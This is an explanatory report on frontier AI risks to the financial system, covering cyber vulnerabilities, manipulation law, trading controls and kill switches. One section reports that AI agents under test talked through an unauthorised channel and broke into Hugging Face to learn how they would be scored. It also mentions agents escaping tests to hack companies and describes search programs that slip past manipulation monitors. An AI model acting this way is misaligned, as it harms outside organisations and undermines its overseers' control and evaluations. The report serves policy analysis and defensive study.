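According to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, stressed the ability to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning onto empty machines, in an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Rebuilding this way removes the intruder's software, but the institution still needs reliable records to load onto the machines. However, a long outage at a clearing house could do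 more damage than a small error caught the same day.

### One supplier, many firms

Suppose 40 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that three or more banks suffer one in the same year is about 0.75%, and the chance that all 40 do is practically zero. If all 40 instead depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, there is a 1% chance that all of them are hit at once. The average number of affected banks is 0.4 a year in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own risk would see no difference. The same problem arises when traders all use one language model, except that the traders sell at the same time, whereas the banks stop operating at the same time.

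This has already happened on a small scale. In January 2023, criminals used ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, against ION, a company whose software processes derivatives trades. The attack affected dozens of its clients, and some brokers had to process trades by hand. The American regulator CFTC had to delay its weekly report on traders' positions because it did not have the data. The clients would have had this problem even if their own computers had been perfectly secure.

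The Bank of England points out that a supplier might cause such disruption without being successfully attacked, by shutting down a shared service as a precaution. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) calls the damage that one breach can cause its "blast radius" and identifies the growth of this radius as the main danger to financial stability.

Firms often don't know all the suppliers they share. Two banks may use different payment programs that both contain the same small piece of open-source code. The ESRB notes that the EU's registers of technology suppliers may miss such indirect dependencies, and that some institutions don't have to keep one.

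Firms also have too little reason to look for shared flaws. Suppose it costs €100,000 to find a flaw in a program that 40 banks use, and finding it saves each bank €20,000. No bank would pay for the search on its own, although together they would save €800,000. Aldasoro and colleagues use this kind of argument to justify coordinated searches and information sharing.

### The defenders' head start

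Defenders can use the same models, and often get them first. Anthropic and OpenAI initially gave their strongest hacking models only to selected technology companies, banks and governments, so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals found them. This worked well for some software. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number, according to the Bank of England. Aldasoro and colleagues report a sixfold increase, presumably because they compare it with a month when the number had already risen.

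Defenders keep this advantage until attackers can get similar models. The biggest worry is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models lag the best closed models by only four to eight months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Attackers may not have to wait that long, since they can steal a closed model, get around its safeguards or take over a trusted customer's account.

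The six-and-a-half-month head start of closed models over open-weight ones protects a bank only while a flaw remains secret, and a patch reveals the flaw. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on day 0, the maker releases a patch on day 90, and an open-weight model able to find the same flaw appears on day 195. If attackers had to wait for the open-weight model, a bank would have 105 days to install the patch, which is enough even for the old system in the table. But the ESRB says that current models can already work backwards from a patch consistently and very quickly, so the bank has about a day.

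Finding flaws is also the easiest part of the defenders' work. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 (7%) to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but somebody has to check them, then write, test and install a patch for each real flaw. A bank has to keep its payments running during repairs, whereas an attacker needs only one usable flaw and doesn't mind if the exploit crashes a few machines.

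Old systems make this worse. Some banks still depend on programs whose developers have retired and whose suppliers no longer issue patches. Others can't act until a supplier does. After reviewing several firms, the FCA warned that frontier AI might expose weaknesses in their existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*. Smaller firms have fewer programs to maintain, but also fewer specialists.

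The head start is not equally available either. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from European institutions, citing American export controls. The ESRB advised the EU not to assume it will get early access to future models.

Still, a firm can survive an unpatched flaw. It can cut an old system off from the internet, limit which computers may connect to it, and watch for unusual activity, so that an attacker who completes the first stage fails at the third. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. That seems plausible for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws. But firms keep adding new code, and Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the number of fixes will fall again.

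### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

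*AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bailey's letter cited this break-in, although it was not an attack on finance. Banks usually ask who might attack them and what that person would gain. No person wanted this break-in, so a bank could suffer a similar one even if no thief or spy had any interest in it.

Hugging Face is also a shared supplier. Trading firms that build on open models may download them from such a site, and an intruder who replaced a popular model with an altered copy could reach many firms at once. The agents' apparent aim was to learn about their own test, so there is no reason to assume they tried this.

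The break-in also weakens one of the reassuring arguments. When the Bank of England finished its July report in June, the best evidence came from simulated networks without defenders, whereas Hugging Face is a real company with real security. One success is still little evidence of how often such attacks would work, and a clearing house should be better protected than a website built for sharing. But it was not the only case. Muncaster's report mentions several incidents in which agents escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations, including three companies that Anthropic's Claude breached.

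### Weaknesses in cryptography

Frontier models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December 2026. The companies had told the American government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the details. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. According to Digg, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

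Finance depends on cryptography. A bank that receives a payment instruction checks its digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. If an attacker could forge signatures, the bank would accept her instructions as genuine, and its records would show nothing unusual. Patching the bank's software would not help if the flaw were in the mathematical method.

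Not every weakness is that serious. Cryptographers use the word for anything that makes a method easier to break than its designers intended. Suppose finding a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps and a new trick reduces this to 2¹²⁰. The attack is now 256 times faster, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years. Because the two companies have kept the details to themselves, outsiders can't tell whether their findings are similarly harmless or affect methods that banks rely on.

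Replacing a cryptographic method takes much longer than installing a patch, because the sender and receiver both have to change and the old method may be built into payment cards and other hardware. Finance already has to make such a change because large quantum computers could break many of today's digital signatures. Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported on 30 November that the Bank had stressed the need for speed. The AI findings are another reason to hurry. They are also a reason to build systems in which firms can easily replace one method with another, because AI may find flaws in the new methods too.

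An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages today and read them once someone breaks the encryption. This hardly matters for the pension fund's order, since nobody can profit from it after the fund has finished buying, but customers' account details could stay sensitive for decades.

### Warnings and recorded losses

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches for risks to the global financial system. In August, its chair warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence throughout the system. The FSB (2026) calls this the most immediate concern to the financial system. The most immediate concern need not be the largest or most likely one, and the letter also warned of a disorderly fall in markets because of government debt, private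 credit and high share prices.

Officials disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and says that no fully effective protection exists yet. The Bank of England's July report left the matter open, saying the outcome would depend on how fast models improve, how soon criminals get them and how quickly firms adapt. By November, the Bank was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat because of advances in AI agents and open-weight models, and pointed to recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control their agents.

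The latest warning, reported on 3 December in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026), included a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Supplier patching is a bottleneck because a bank can't install a patch that its supplier hasn't written.

The many warnings issued in one year are less independent than they look. Bailey signed the FSB's letter and also chairs the committee responsible for the Bank of England's reports. The ESRB, the Bank, and Aldasoro and colleagues all rely heavily on the same AISI tests.

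The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how people use these models in practice. It illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios, to which it explicitly assigns no likelihood. In one, criminals attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms until customers move their money to larger banks. In another, foreign spies remain in the computer systems of large banks and central banks for months. In the worst, a hostile state disrupts clearing and payments, spreads false information to worsen the panic and then leaks its AI model to criminals.

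The available figures do not measure AI-assisted attacks on finance. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that Britain had more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. But these incidents affected all parts of the economy and happened before Mythos Preview existed. In the Bank's survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named a cyberattack among the five greatest risks to the British financial system. The survey measures concern, and the Bank ran it before the companies announced their latest models.

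A count of successful break-ins would not show how much AI contributed to them. Aldasoro and colleagues report that breaches rose markedly in 2025, but that the data are incomplete and contain little information about the tools used, partly because attackers don't report their own crimes. A victim can often tell which flaw an intruder used, but not whether a person or a model found it. The Binance theft was enormous, but the thieves got in through infected downloads, and the published details include no mention of a flaw found by AI. Neither the ESRB nor Aldasoro and colleagues report a loss at an exchange, clearing house or payment system caused by such a flaw.

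That is weak reassurance, because these models had existed for only a few months at the time, and a spy or a careful thief might still be undetected. Better incident reports would help, and so might the Bank of England's plan to include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand disruption (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once. Both could show how long recovery takes, but not how often firms will need to recover.

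## Law, surveillance and trading controls

In both the United States and Europe, some legal duties apply even when a trading program teaches itself to spoof and nobody intended it to. These duties are overlooked in the argument that such a program escapes the law because market manipulation requires intent. According to that argument, a learning program has no intent, and its owner only wanted good prices and never asked for false orders, so nobody committed the manipulation that lost other investors money. The argument is strongest for spoofing in the United States and much weaker in Europe.

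### Intent in American law

Rule 10b-5, the main American anti-fraud rule for shares and other securities, requires a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that carelessness is not enough, but left open whether recklessness is. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, usually in the strict sense of ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

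The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces separate rules for derivatives. Under these rules, spoofing requires an intent to cancel an order before execution, and the CFTC said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. But its Rule 180.1 bans manipulative schemes that are intentional or reckless, so the CFTC may still have a case when it cannot prove an intent to cancel.

The design of a program can also be evidence of a person's intent. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial for spoofing. He had paid a programmer to write his trading software, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted decoy orders, so the jury did not have to consider whether the program itself had intent. Holding the software's developer responsible is harder. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for the flash-crash spoofer Navinder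 Sarao, but dropped the case in 2019 after the jury could not agree.

When a program learns to spoof through reinforcement learning, nobody has asked for decoy orders, but its owner may still find out about them. If his own monitoring system reports the same pattern of cancelled orders every day and he leaves the program running, he begins to look reckless, and eventually he looks as if he wants the result. A language-model agent may even write down a plan to push the price, which the owner could have read even though the plan is not his own intention.

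Some duties apply regardless of intent. Since 2010, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with direct access to a market to control the orders they send. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, although nobody had meant to disrupt the market. Firms that register with the CFTC have a similar duty to supervise their business. A private investor whose agent learns to spoof has no such duty, so the supposed gap is largest for private investors, who also have the weakest controls.

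### Effects in European law

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effect. An order, a trade or "any other behaviour" counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it holds a price at an artificial level. The trader has a defence if she shows that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. This part of the article does not mention intent, so if a firm's program learns to spoof, a regulator can fine the firm without showing that anyone wanted the program to do so.

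A trader's state of mind still matters for false information, because people who spread it are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. It also matters for criminal punishment, because EU law requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

The table applies both systems to a trading firm whose program has placed and cancelled misleading orders. It is simplified, and the lower rows are predictions about cases that courts have had little chance to decide.

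| What the firm did | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the program to spoof | Spoofing and fraud | Manipulation, and a crime if serious |
| Saw the pattern and let it continue | Probably reckless, possibly intentional | Manipulation, perhaps a crime |
| Never tested or monitored the program | Failure to supervise | Manipulation, and a breach of the testing rules |
| Tested it, monitored it and stopped it at once | Probably not liable | Possibly manipulation, with a smaller penalty |

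Even under an effects test, a regulator usually has to ask what an order was for to decide whether it was misleading. A pension fund that bids for 200,000 shares signals demand and raises the price, as a manipulative bid can, but its signal is accurate because the fund wants the shares.

Article 12 may also cover attacks on AI that involve no orders. AFM argues that regulators may need to reinterpret "any other behaviour" to include poisoned datasets and misinformation that create misleading signals and materially affect prices. This seems unnecessary for a fabricated news story, since Article 12 already bans spreading false information. The change would matter more when someone quietly alters a dataset that only trading programs read. AFM also wants surveillance to look for manipulation in the data, because a supervisor who sees only orders could find the program that traded on false data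 but not the person who planted it.

### Who should answer for the program?

Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. He raises the question because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human instruction.

The law could make owners liable for any harm their programs cause, whether or not they intended it. Suppose a program has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of losses to others, and €50,000 of extra testing would remove the danger. An owner liable only for intended harm has no financial reason to pay for the tests, but one liable for all harm would avoid an average loss of €100,000 a year by spending the €50,000. This works only if the owner has the money to pay for the harm and somebody can prove which program caused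 it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a doctoral thesis in law, proposes reforms for the EU. It calls for a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and for several layers of criminal and administrative liability, because the present system is too fragmented to deter misconduct. Supervisors would judge how programs behave, and would combine data from different markets and countries in a shared EU surveillance system. The thesis also proposes modelling requirements for trading AI on the EU's AI Act, so that they become stricter as the risk increases. This would abandon the principle that financial rules treat all technologies alike.

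A shared surveillance system is the easiest of these to defend, because a trader can place false orders on one exchange and profit on another. The definition based on harm is harder to defend. It would have to exclude losses caused by ordinary trading, such as when a large purchase raises the price for the next buyer. It might also cover the owner of a hijacked agent, who is a victim as well as the apparent source of the orders.

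Even with a perfect definition, somebody has to be held responsible. AFM proposes that every agent able to send, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status, so that an owner could not disown later generations of the agent she started. AFM adds that if agents began trading directly with one another outside the exchanges, their network might need a licence as a trading venue.

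The proposal is less specific about who the sponsor should be. AFM would leave responsibility with those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. For one private investor's agent, that could include the investor, her broker, the company that sold the agent and the developer of its language model. With a single name in a register, investigators would know whom to contact first, but not how to divide liability among these parties.

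American regulators are still asking such questions. In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public discussions on financial technology, the first of which took place on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), the agenda had two sessions. The first covered how very advanced AI, which the CFTC calls "Super Intelligence", might change trading, risk management and oversight in derivatives markets. The second covered AI agents that carry out transactions for people, and which CFTC requirements apply when they do. Most of the listed speakers came from companies, and the agenda included no regulatory decision.

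At the forum, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable for the actions of software that trades cryptocurrency for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). His example was a refrigerator that stakes ether, locking up the currency to earn a reward. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig asked the industry for its views and promised a "grounded" approach that would take account of the risks.

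### Tests and limits before trading

Courts act after the damage is done, so markets also rely on controls that stop bad orders or catch them early. The most detailed European rules for these controls are in RTS 6, a regulation for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does what the firm intends, keeps working under stress and does not contribute to disorderly markets. The firm then introduces the algorithm cautiously, with limits on the number and value of its orders. Each year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months.

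Once the algorithm is trading, pre-trade checks examine every order and reject any that are too large or too far from the current price. They also limit how many messages the firm can send. Another check disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, and the strategy stays off until a member of staff turns it back on. Staff monitor trading as it happens, and the monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds. A separate surveillance system looks for signs of manipulation and lets the firm replay past orders.

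Such limits work well against mistakes. With a midpoint of €10.01 and a 5% price limit, the system would reject a buy order at €100.10 from someone who misplaced a decimal point. But it would accept the spoofer's bid for 5,000 shares at €9.99, because the price is within the limit and €49,950 is not an unusual amount.

The testing rules are poorly suited to programs that learn. A program that retrains every night changes about 250 times a year, and it is unclear when many small changes add up to a substantial one. The AFM warns that later training can weaken earlier safeguards. It wants firms to show that safeguards still work after retraining, and to keep records of each model version, each change to its objective and each human intervention. It also recommends testing whether different models react in the same way at the same time. A single firm can hardly run this test well, because it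 does not have its competitors' programs.

### What TradeGauntlet measured

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such controls prevent and what they cost. Its simulated order book can replay the same random events under different controls. The paper measures sizes against the "reference depth", the typical number of lots (units of trading) that other traders offer at the best prices.

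| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Per-order gate | Rejects an order larger than twice the reference depth, one at a third price level on the same side, or one that would trade with the account's own order |
| Aggregate gate | Also limits the account's total orders on each side, normally to twice the reference depth |
| Throttle | Blocks new orders when cancellations exceed 90% of recent orders, once there are at least 20 |
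| Conduct rules | Raise an alert afterwards if the account traded on one side while showing large orders on the other that it soon cancelled, or if it traded with itself |

A simple script got past the per-order gate by splitting a false order for 60 lots into six orders of ten, each small enough to be accepted. Rules that checked only for single large orders or for orders at several price levels missed the script in all 40 test sessions, while a rule that added up the orders caught it every time.

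When the researchers switched on the aggregate gate, alerts fell from 40 to zero, but this does not show how good the detector is, because the gate keeps the account's displayed orders below the size that triggers an alert. If the reference depth is 20 lots, for example, the gate stops the account from showing more than 40 lots, while the detector needs at least 60 to raise an alert. More generally, if the gate allows m times the reference depth and the detector requires k times, no alert is possible when m is less than k. A firm that installs such a gate therefore cannot learn anything about its agent from the absence of alerts.

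The researchers next gave ordinary trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each, the models either bought 40 lots cheaply or acted as market makers. Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts only by trading with themselves. Deliberate self-trading can be illegal because it creates a false impression of activity, but here a model's new order had simply matched one of its own earlier orders.

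Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 of 30, with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the same reminder only made it trade less. The gates prevented all self-trades, but the aggregate version reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only nine exceeded the cap on total size, which a broker could not have guessed from the control's name.

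These results are mildly reassuring about the two models, though neither had much to gain from manipulation. Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design spoofing that would evade the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording, and a manipulator could use another model or an ordinary search program.

### A program that searches for loopholes

The researchers used such a search program themselves. It varied the number, size, price and timing of false orders, and lost points whenever a schedule triggered an alert. They measured success as

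D = V(responsive) − V(unresponsive)

where V is the trader's final wealth, first in a market where prices respond to visible orders and then in an otherwise identical market where they don't. D therefore shows how much the trader gains from moving the price.

In the test with a strong price response, the six-order script gained 12.1 units per session but triggered an alert in every session. (A unit is one lot times the smallest possible price change.) The search found a schedule that gained 9.8 units, about a fifth less, and triggered no alerts. It placed one order for 40 lots near the best price and cancelled it, then placed a second one five price steps away. Only the second order was still open when the program traded, and it was too far from the best price to count under the alert rules.

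Almost all the schedules lost money overall, because each small genuine trade incurred the cost of the spread. The gain from moving the price only reduced these losses. In one comparison, a patient, legitimate market maker benefited more from the price response than any of the schedules did. A law that defined manipulation by how much a trader gains from moving prices would therefore punish the wrong party.

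Evasion was also harder with real price movements. Schedules from the calm simulated market triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of every 30 sessions when replayed on real prices without a gate. Searching again on real prices reduced this to three or four sessions, but removed about 70% of the gain in the test with the strong response.

With total orders capped at twice the reference depth, the best schedule that any search found gained about 40% less than the best one found without the cap. That estimate may be too high, because the simulation assumes that larger false orders move prices further. In ABIDES, a separate simulator where prices move only because other programs react, showing six times the reference depth moved the price no more than showing the reference depth itself. Halving the cap removed more of the gain, but it shut out two of the legitimate market makers almost entirely, and a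 program buying a large order on a schedule completed 20 percentage points less of it.

### Manipulators and detectors

A detector that learns from examples may do better than fixed rules, which can have loopholes. Nandi and colleagues trained one on seven features of each session, such as the share of orders that the account cancelled. It caught all 2,400 sessions in which the searched schedules had evaded the rules. However, its training examples came from the same family of schedules. Its strongest clue was that these schedules traded immediately while the legitimate programs waited, and a manipulator could remove that difference by waiting too.

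The detector also raised false alerts in 15 of 500 legitimate sessions (3%), all from one busy market maker. Because manipulation is presumably rare, even this rate could make most alerts false. If one session in 1,000 were manipulative, 100,000 sessions would produce 100 correct alerts and about 3,000 false ones, so investigators would have to look at about 31 cases to find one manipulator.

Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is realistic, and TradeGauntlet cannot be used to check because it has no labelled cases of real manipulation. Its researchers wrote the trading programs and the rules, and decided which programs counted as legitimate. They fitted the price response to data from five Nasdaq shares on one day in 2012. Other studies use prosecuted cases, which are better evidence but over-represent spoofers crude enough to get caught.

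In 2020, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman modelled the contest as two programs that learn from each other. One starts with a spoofer's orders and rewrites them to resemble those of a market maker. The other tries to tell the disguised orders from genuine ones. In simplified form, the spoofer's program minimises

suspicion + λ × change from the original orders

If λ is small, the program can disguise the orders so thoroughly that they no longer manipulate the market, while a large λ keeps them effective but easy to recognise. A market simulator then measures how much the rewritten orders still affect the price. The rewritten orders came to resemble the market maker's and looked quite different from Wang and Wellman's original spoofing orders.

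The purpose is to give detectors examples of manipulation that nobody has yet tried. A detector trained this way should be harder to fool, but only with tricks the rewriting program can invent. A manipulator can run the same contest privately and stop when the detector no longer flags her orders. The model also leaves out an advantage she has over a supervisor, which is that she can watch the market every day, while the supervisor may wait years to learn whether an alert was correct.

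### Regulators' own use of AI

Supervisors are also adopting AI. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor firms' exposures and communications. The CFTC is building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026) suggested that AI agents could help central banks work out how a crisis might unfold, possibly with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system.

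These tools could help with the 3,000 false alerts, for instance by comparing each one with the news and the trader's other accounts. But they share the weaknesses of the systems they monitor. If a language model reads traders' messages for signs of fraud, a suspect could hide instructions to it in those messages. A regulator's model that learns from past cases may miss new methods for the same reason that TradeGauntlet's detector might.

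International bodies are trying to agree on how firms should manage AI. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for responsible AI adoption. The board cannot fine banks or brokers, so it will depend on national regulators to apply the practices.

### Kill switches

In case testing and surveillance fail, RTS 6 requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its open orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one strategy and leave the rest running.

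Knight's staff had no kill switch in 2012. They tried to repair the software while it was trading, and spread the fault by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. A kill switch would have limited the loss but not reversed what had already been lost. Knight would still have owned shares it didn't want, because cancelling orders does not sell what a program has bought. Switching off a market maker's program can even increase the risk if the program was about to sell or hedge a position.

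Breeden asked in a speech whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. One reason was that agents may drift from their original goals. Project Logos could explore such guardrails, along with the milder idea of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) connects the speech with criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected that description in April, according to Insurance Journal. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

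A switch that stops only AI trading would need a way to identify AI orders. European firms already tag each order with a code identifying the algorithm behind it, but the code does not show which language model the algorithm uses or where it gets its news. If one developer's model began to misread headlines, the authorities could not pick out the orders that depended on it. The switch would also miss orders placed by a person following an AI agent's advice, because they look like any other human orders.

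Stopping AI trading while everyone else continues could empty the order book. Suppose AI market makers had placed the bids at €10.00 and €9.99 in the small order book at the beginning. If a switch removed those bids, someone selling 400 shares would get €9.98 instead of €10.00. In a panic, the switch would remove the buyers the market most needed, and the remaining bids might be much lower.

### Stopping the whole market

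The alternative is to halt trading for everyone, which American exchanges already do with market-wide circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares that rise or fall too fast.

A trading pause gives people time to check a rumour, find a faulty program or raise money to buy. The five-second stop in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash was enough for prices to begin recovering. Pauses are most useful when the cause of the disruption is a mistake that somebody can quickly correct.

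A halt can also make a panic worse. Investors who expect the market to close may sell early while they still can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. On its fourth day, prices hit the second limit almost as soon as trading resumed after the first halt, and the session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close together that investors had reason to sell quickly.

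Partial halts cause other problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they were reluctant to buy it, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Someone who has to raise cash during a halt may also sell whatever is still trading, such as foreign shares or bitcoin. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, and no authority can halt trading on all of them.

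Whether to stop a market depends on what is causing the fall. Let p be the probability that it comes from a fault, B the benefit of stopping a faulty fall and C the cost of interrupting a genuine one. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit is €2 billion and the cost €1 billion, the authorities should stop the market once they think a fault is more than 33% likely. If the cost is €6 billion, they should wait until they think it is more than 75% likely. They would have to decide within minutes, and nobody has good estimates of the benefit or the cost.

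An automatic rule avoids the judgement by looking only at prices, but it can miss a fault. The American circuit breaker responds only to falls, so it could not have stopped the rise that followed the false tariff report in April 2025. If a similar rule for rises had halted trading at 10:15, two minutes after the large X account repeated the rumour, the market would have reopened at 10:30, three minutes before CNBC reported the White House's denial.

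## What must be measured to estimate the risk

When to halt a market, how much a broker should spend on testing, and which agents a regulator should restrict all depend on how often AI will cause trouble and how much each case will cost. Nobody has these figures for the market as a whole, though some are much easier to obtain than others.

### The parts of an estimate

An estimate for any one kind of attack has to answer five questions:

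- Can an attacker do it with the access and money she is likely to have?
- How many systems have the weakness?
- How far would prices move, or how long would a service stop?
- Would anyone notice in time to limit the damage?
- Would the attacker make money?

Most research on attacks against trading AI addresses the first question. The answers combine roughly as

harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

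The harm from each successful attempt depends on how many systems have the weakness and how strongly the market reacts. The number of attempts depends partly on the likely profit and the chance of getting caught. If there is no attacker, as when programs learn to collude, the number of firms using such programs replaces the number of attempts.

The errors also multiply, so if each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. A single figure for the risk of AI in markets would therefore mean little. Working through one case is more useful because it shows which numbers are missing.

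### One false report and 200 agents

Suppose a false report makes 200 trading agents each sell $250,000 of the same share. Investors normally trade $500 million of it a day, and its daily volatility is 2%. The square-root law of market impact gives the expected fall:

price move ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Y is a constant close to 1. The agents sell $50 million in total, a tenth of the daily volume, so with Y = 1 the price falls by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. If only 20 of the agents react, they sell a tenth as much, or 1% of the daily volume, but the price still falls by 0.2%, almost a third of the full fall.

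The evidence for the square root is unusually good. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) examined every trading account in the liquid shares of the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years and found an average exponent of 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The constant is less certain. It averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo shares. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) obtained 0.69 for Apple shares but had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same order. Correcting for the likely error halves the Apple figure to 0.34.

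| Value of Y | Fall if 200 agents sell | Fall if 20 agents sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63% | 0.20% |
| 0.84 (Tokyo) | 0.53% | 0.17% |
| 0.69 (Apple, uncorrected) | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 0.34 (Apple, corrected) | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The calculation adds up the agents' sales before taking the square root. If each sale instead moved the price separately and the moves added up, the fall would be almost 9%. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, compared the two methods on 7.7 million orders from American institutional investors and found that the price responds to the net total of all orders. The fall therefore also depends on what other investors trade that day. If they bought $50 million, they would offset the agents' sales completely. If they were already selling $50 million, the agents would add only about 0.26 percentage points to the fall.

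Speed is a bigger source of doubt. The law describes orders that traders split up and carry out over time, whereas agents that read the same post may all sell within a minute. Bucci and colleagues left out orders that took two minutes or less, and orders that made up 30% or more of all trading while they were being carried out. If trading were spread evenly over the day, investors would trade about $1.3 million of this share per minute, and the agents would have to spread their sales over more than two hours to stay under that 30% limit. The agents' total sales are also at the upper end of the range in which the law worked well, 0.1% to 10% of daily volume.

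Researchers disagree about how much an order's speed affects its impact. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) reports that an order has essentially the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of trading during its execution. *Market impacts and the life cycle of investors orders* (2014) reports that impact is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of an order's duration. By that formula, selling in one minute rather than 130 would multiply the fall by 3.4, from 0.6% to about 2%. Such a fast sale is far outside the range of orders that either paper describes, so 2% is not a forecast, but 0.6% could easily be too low.

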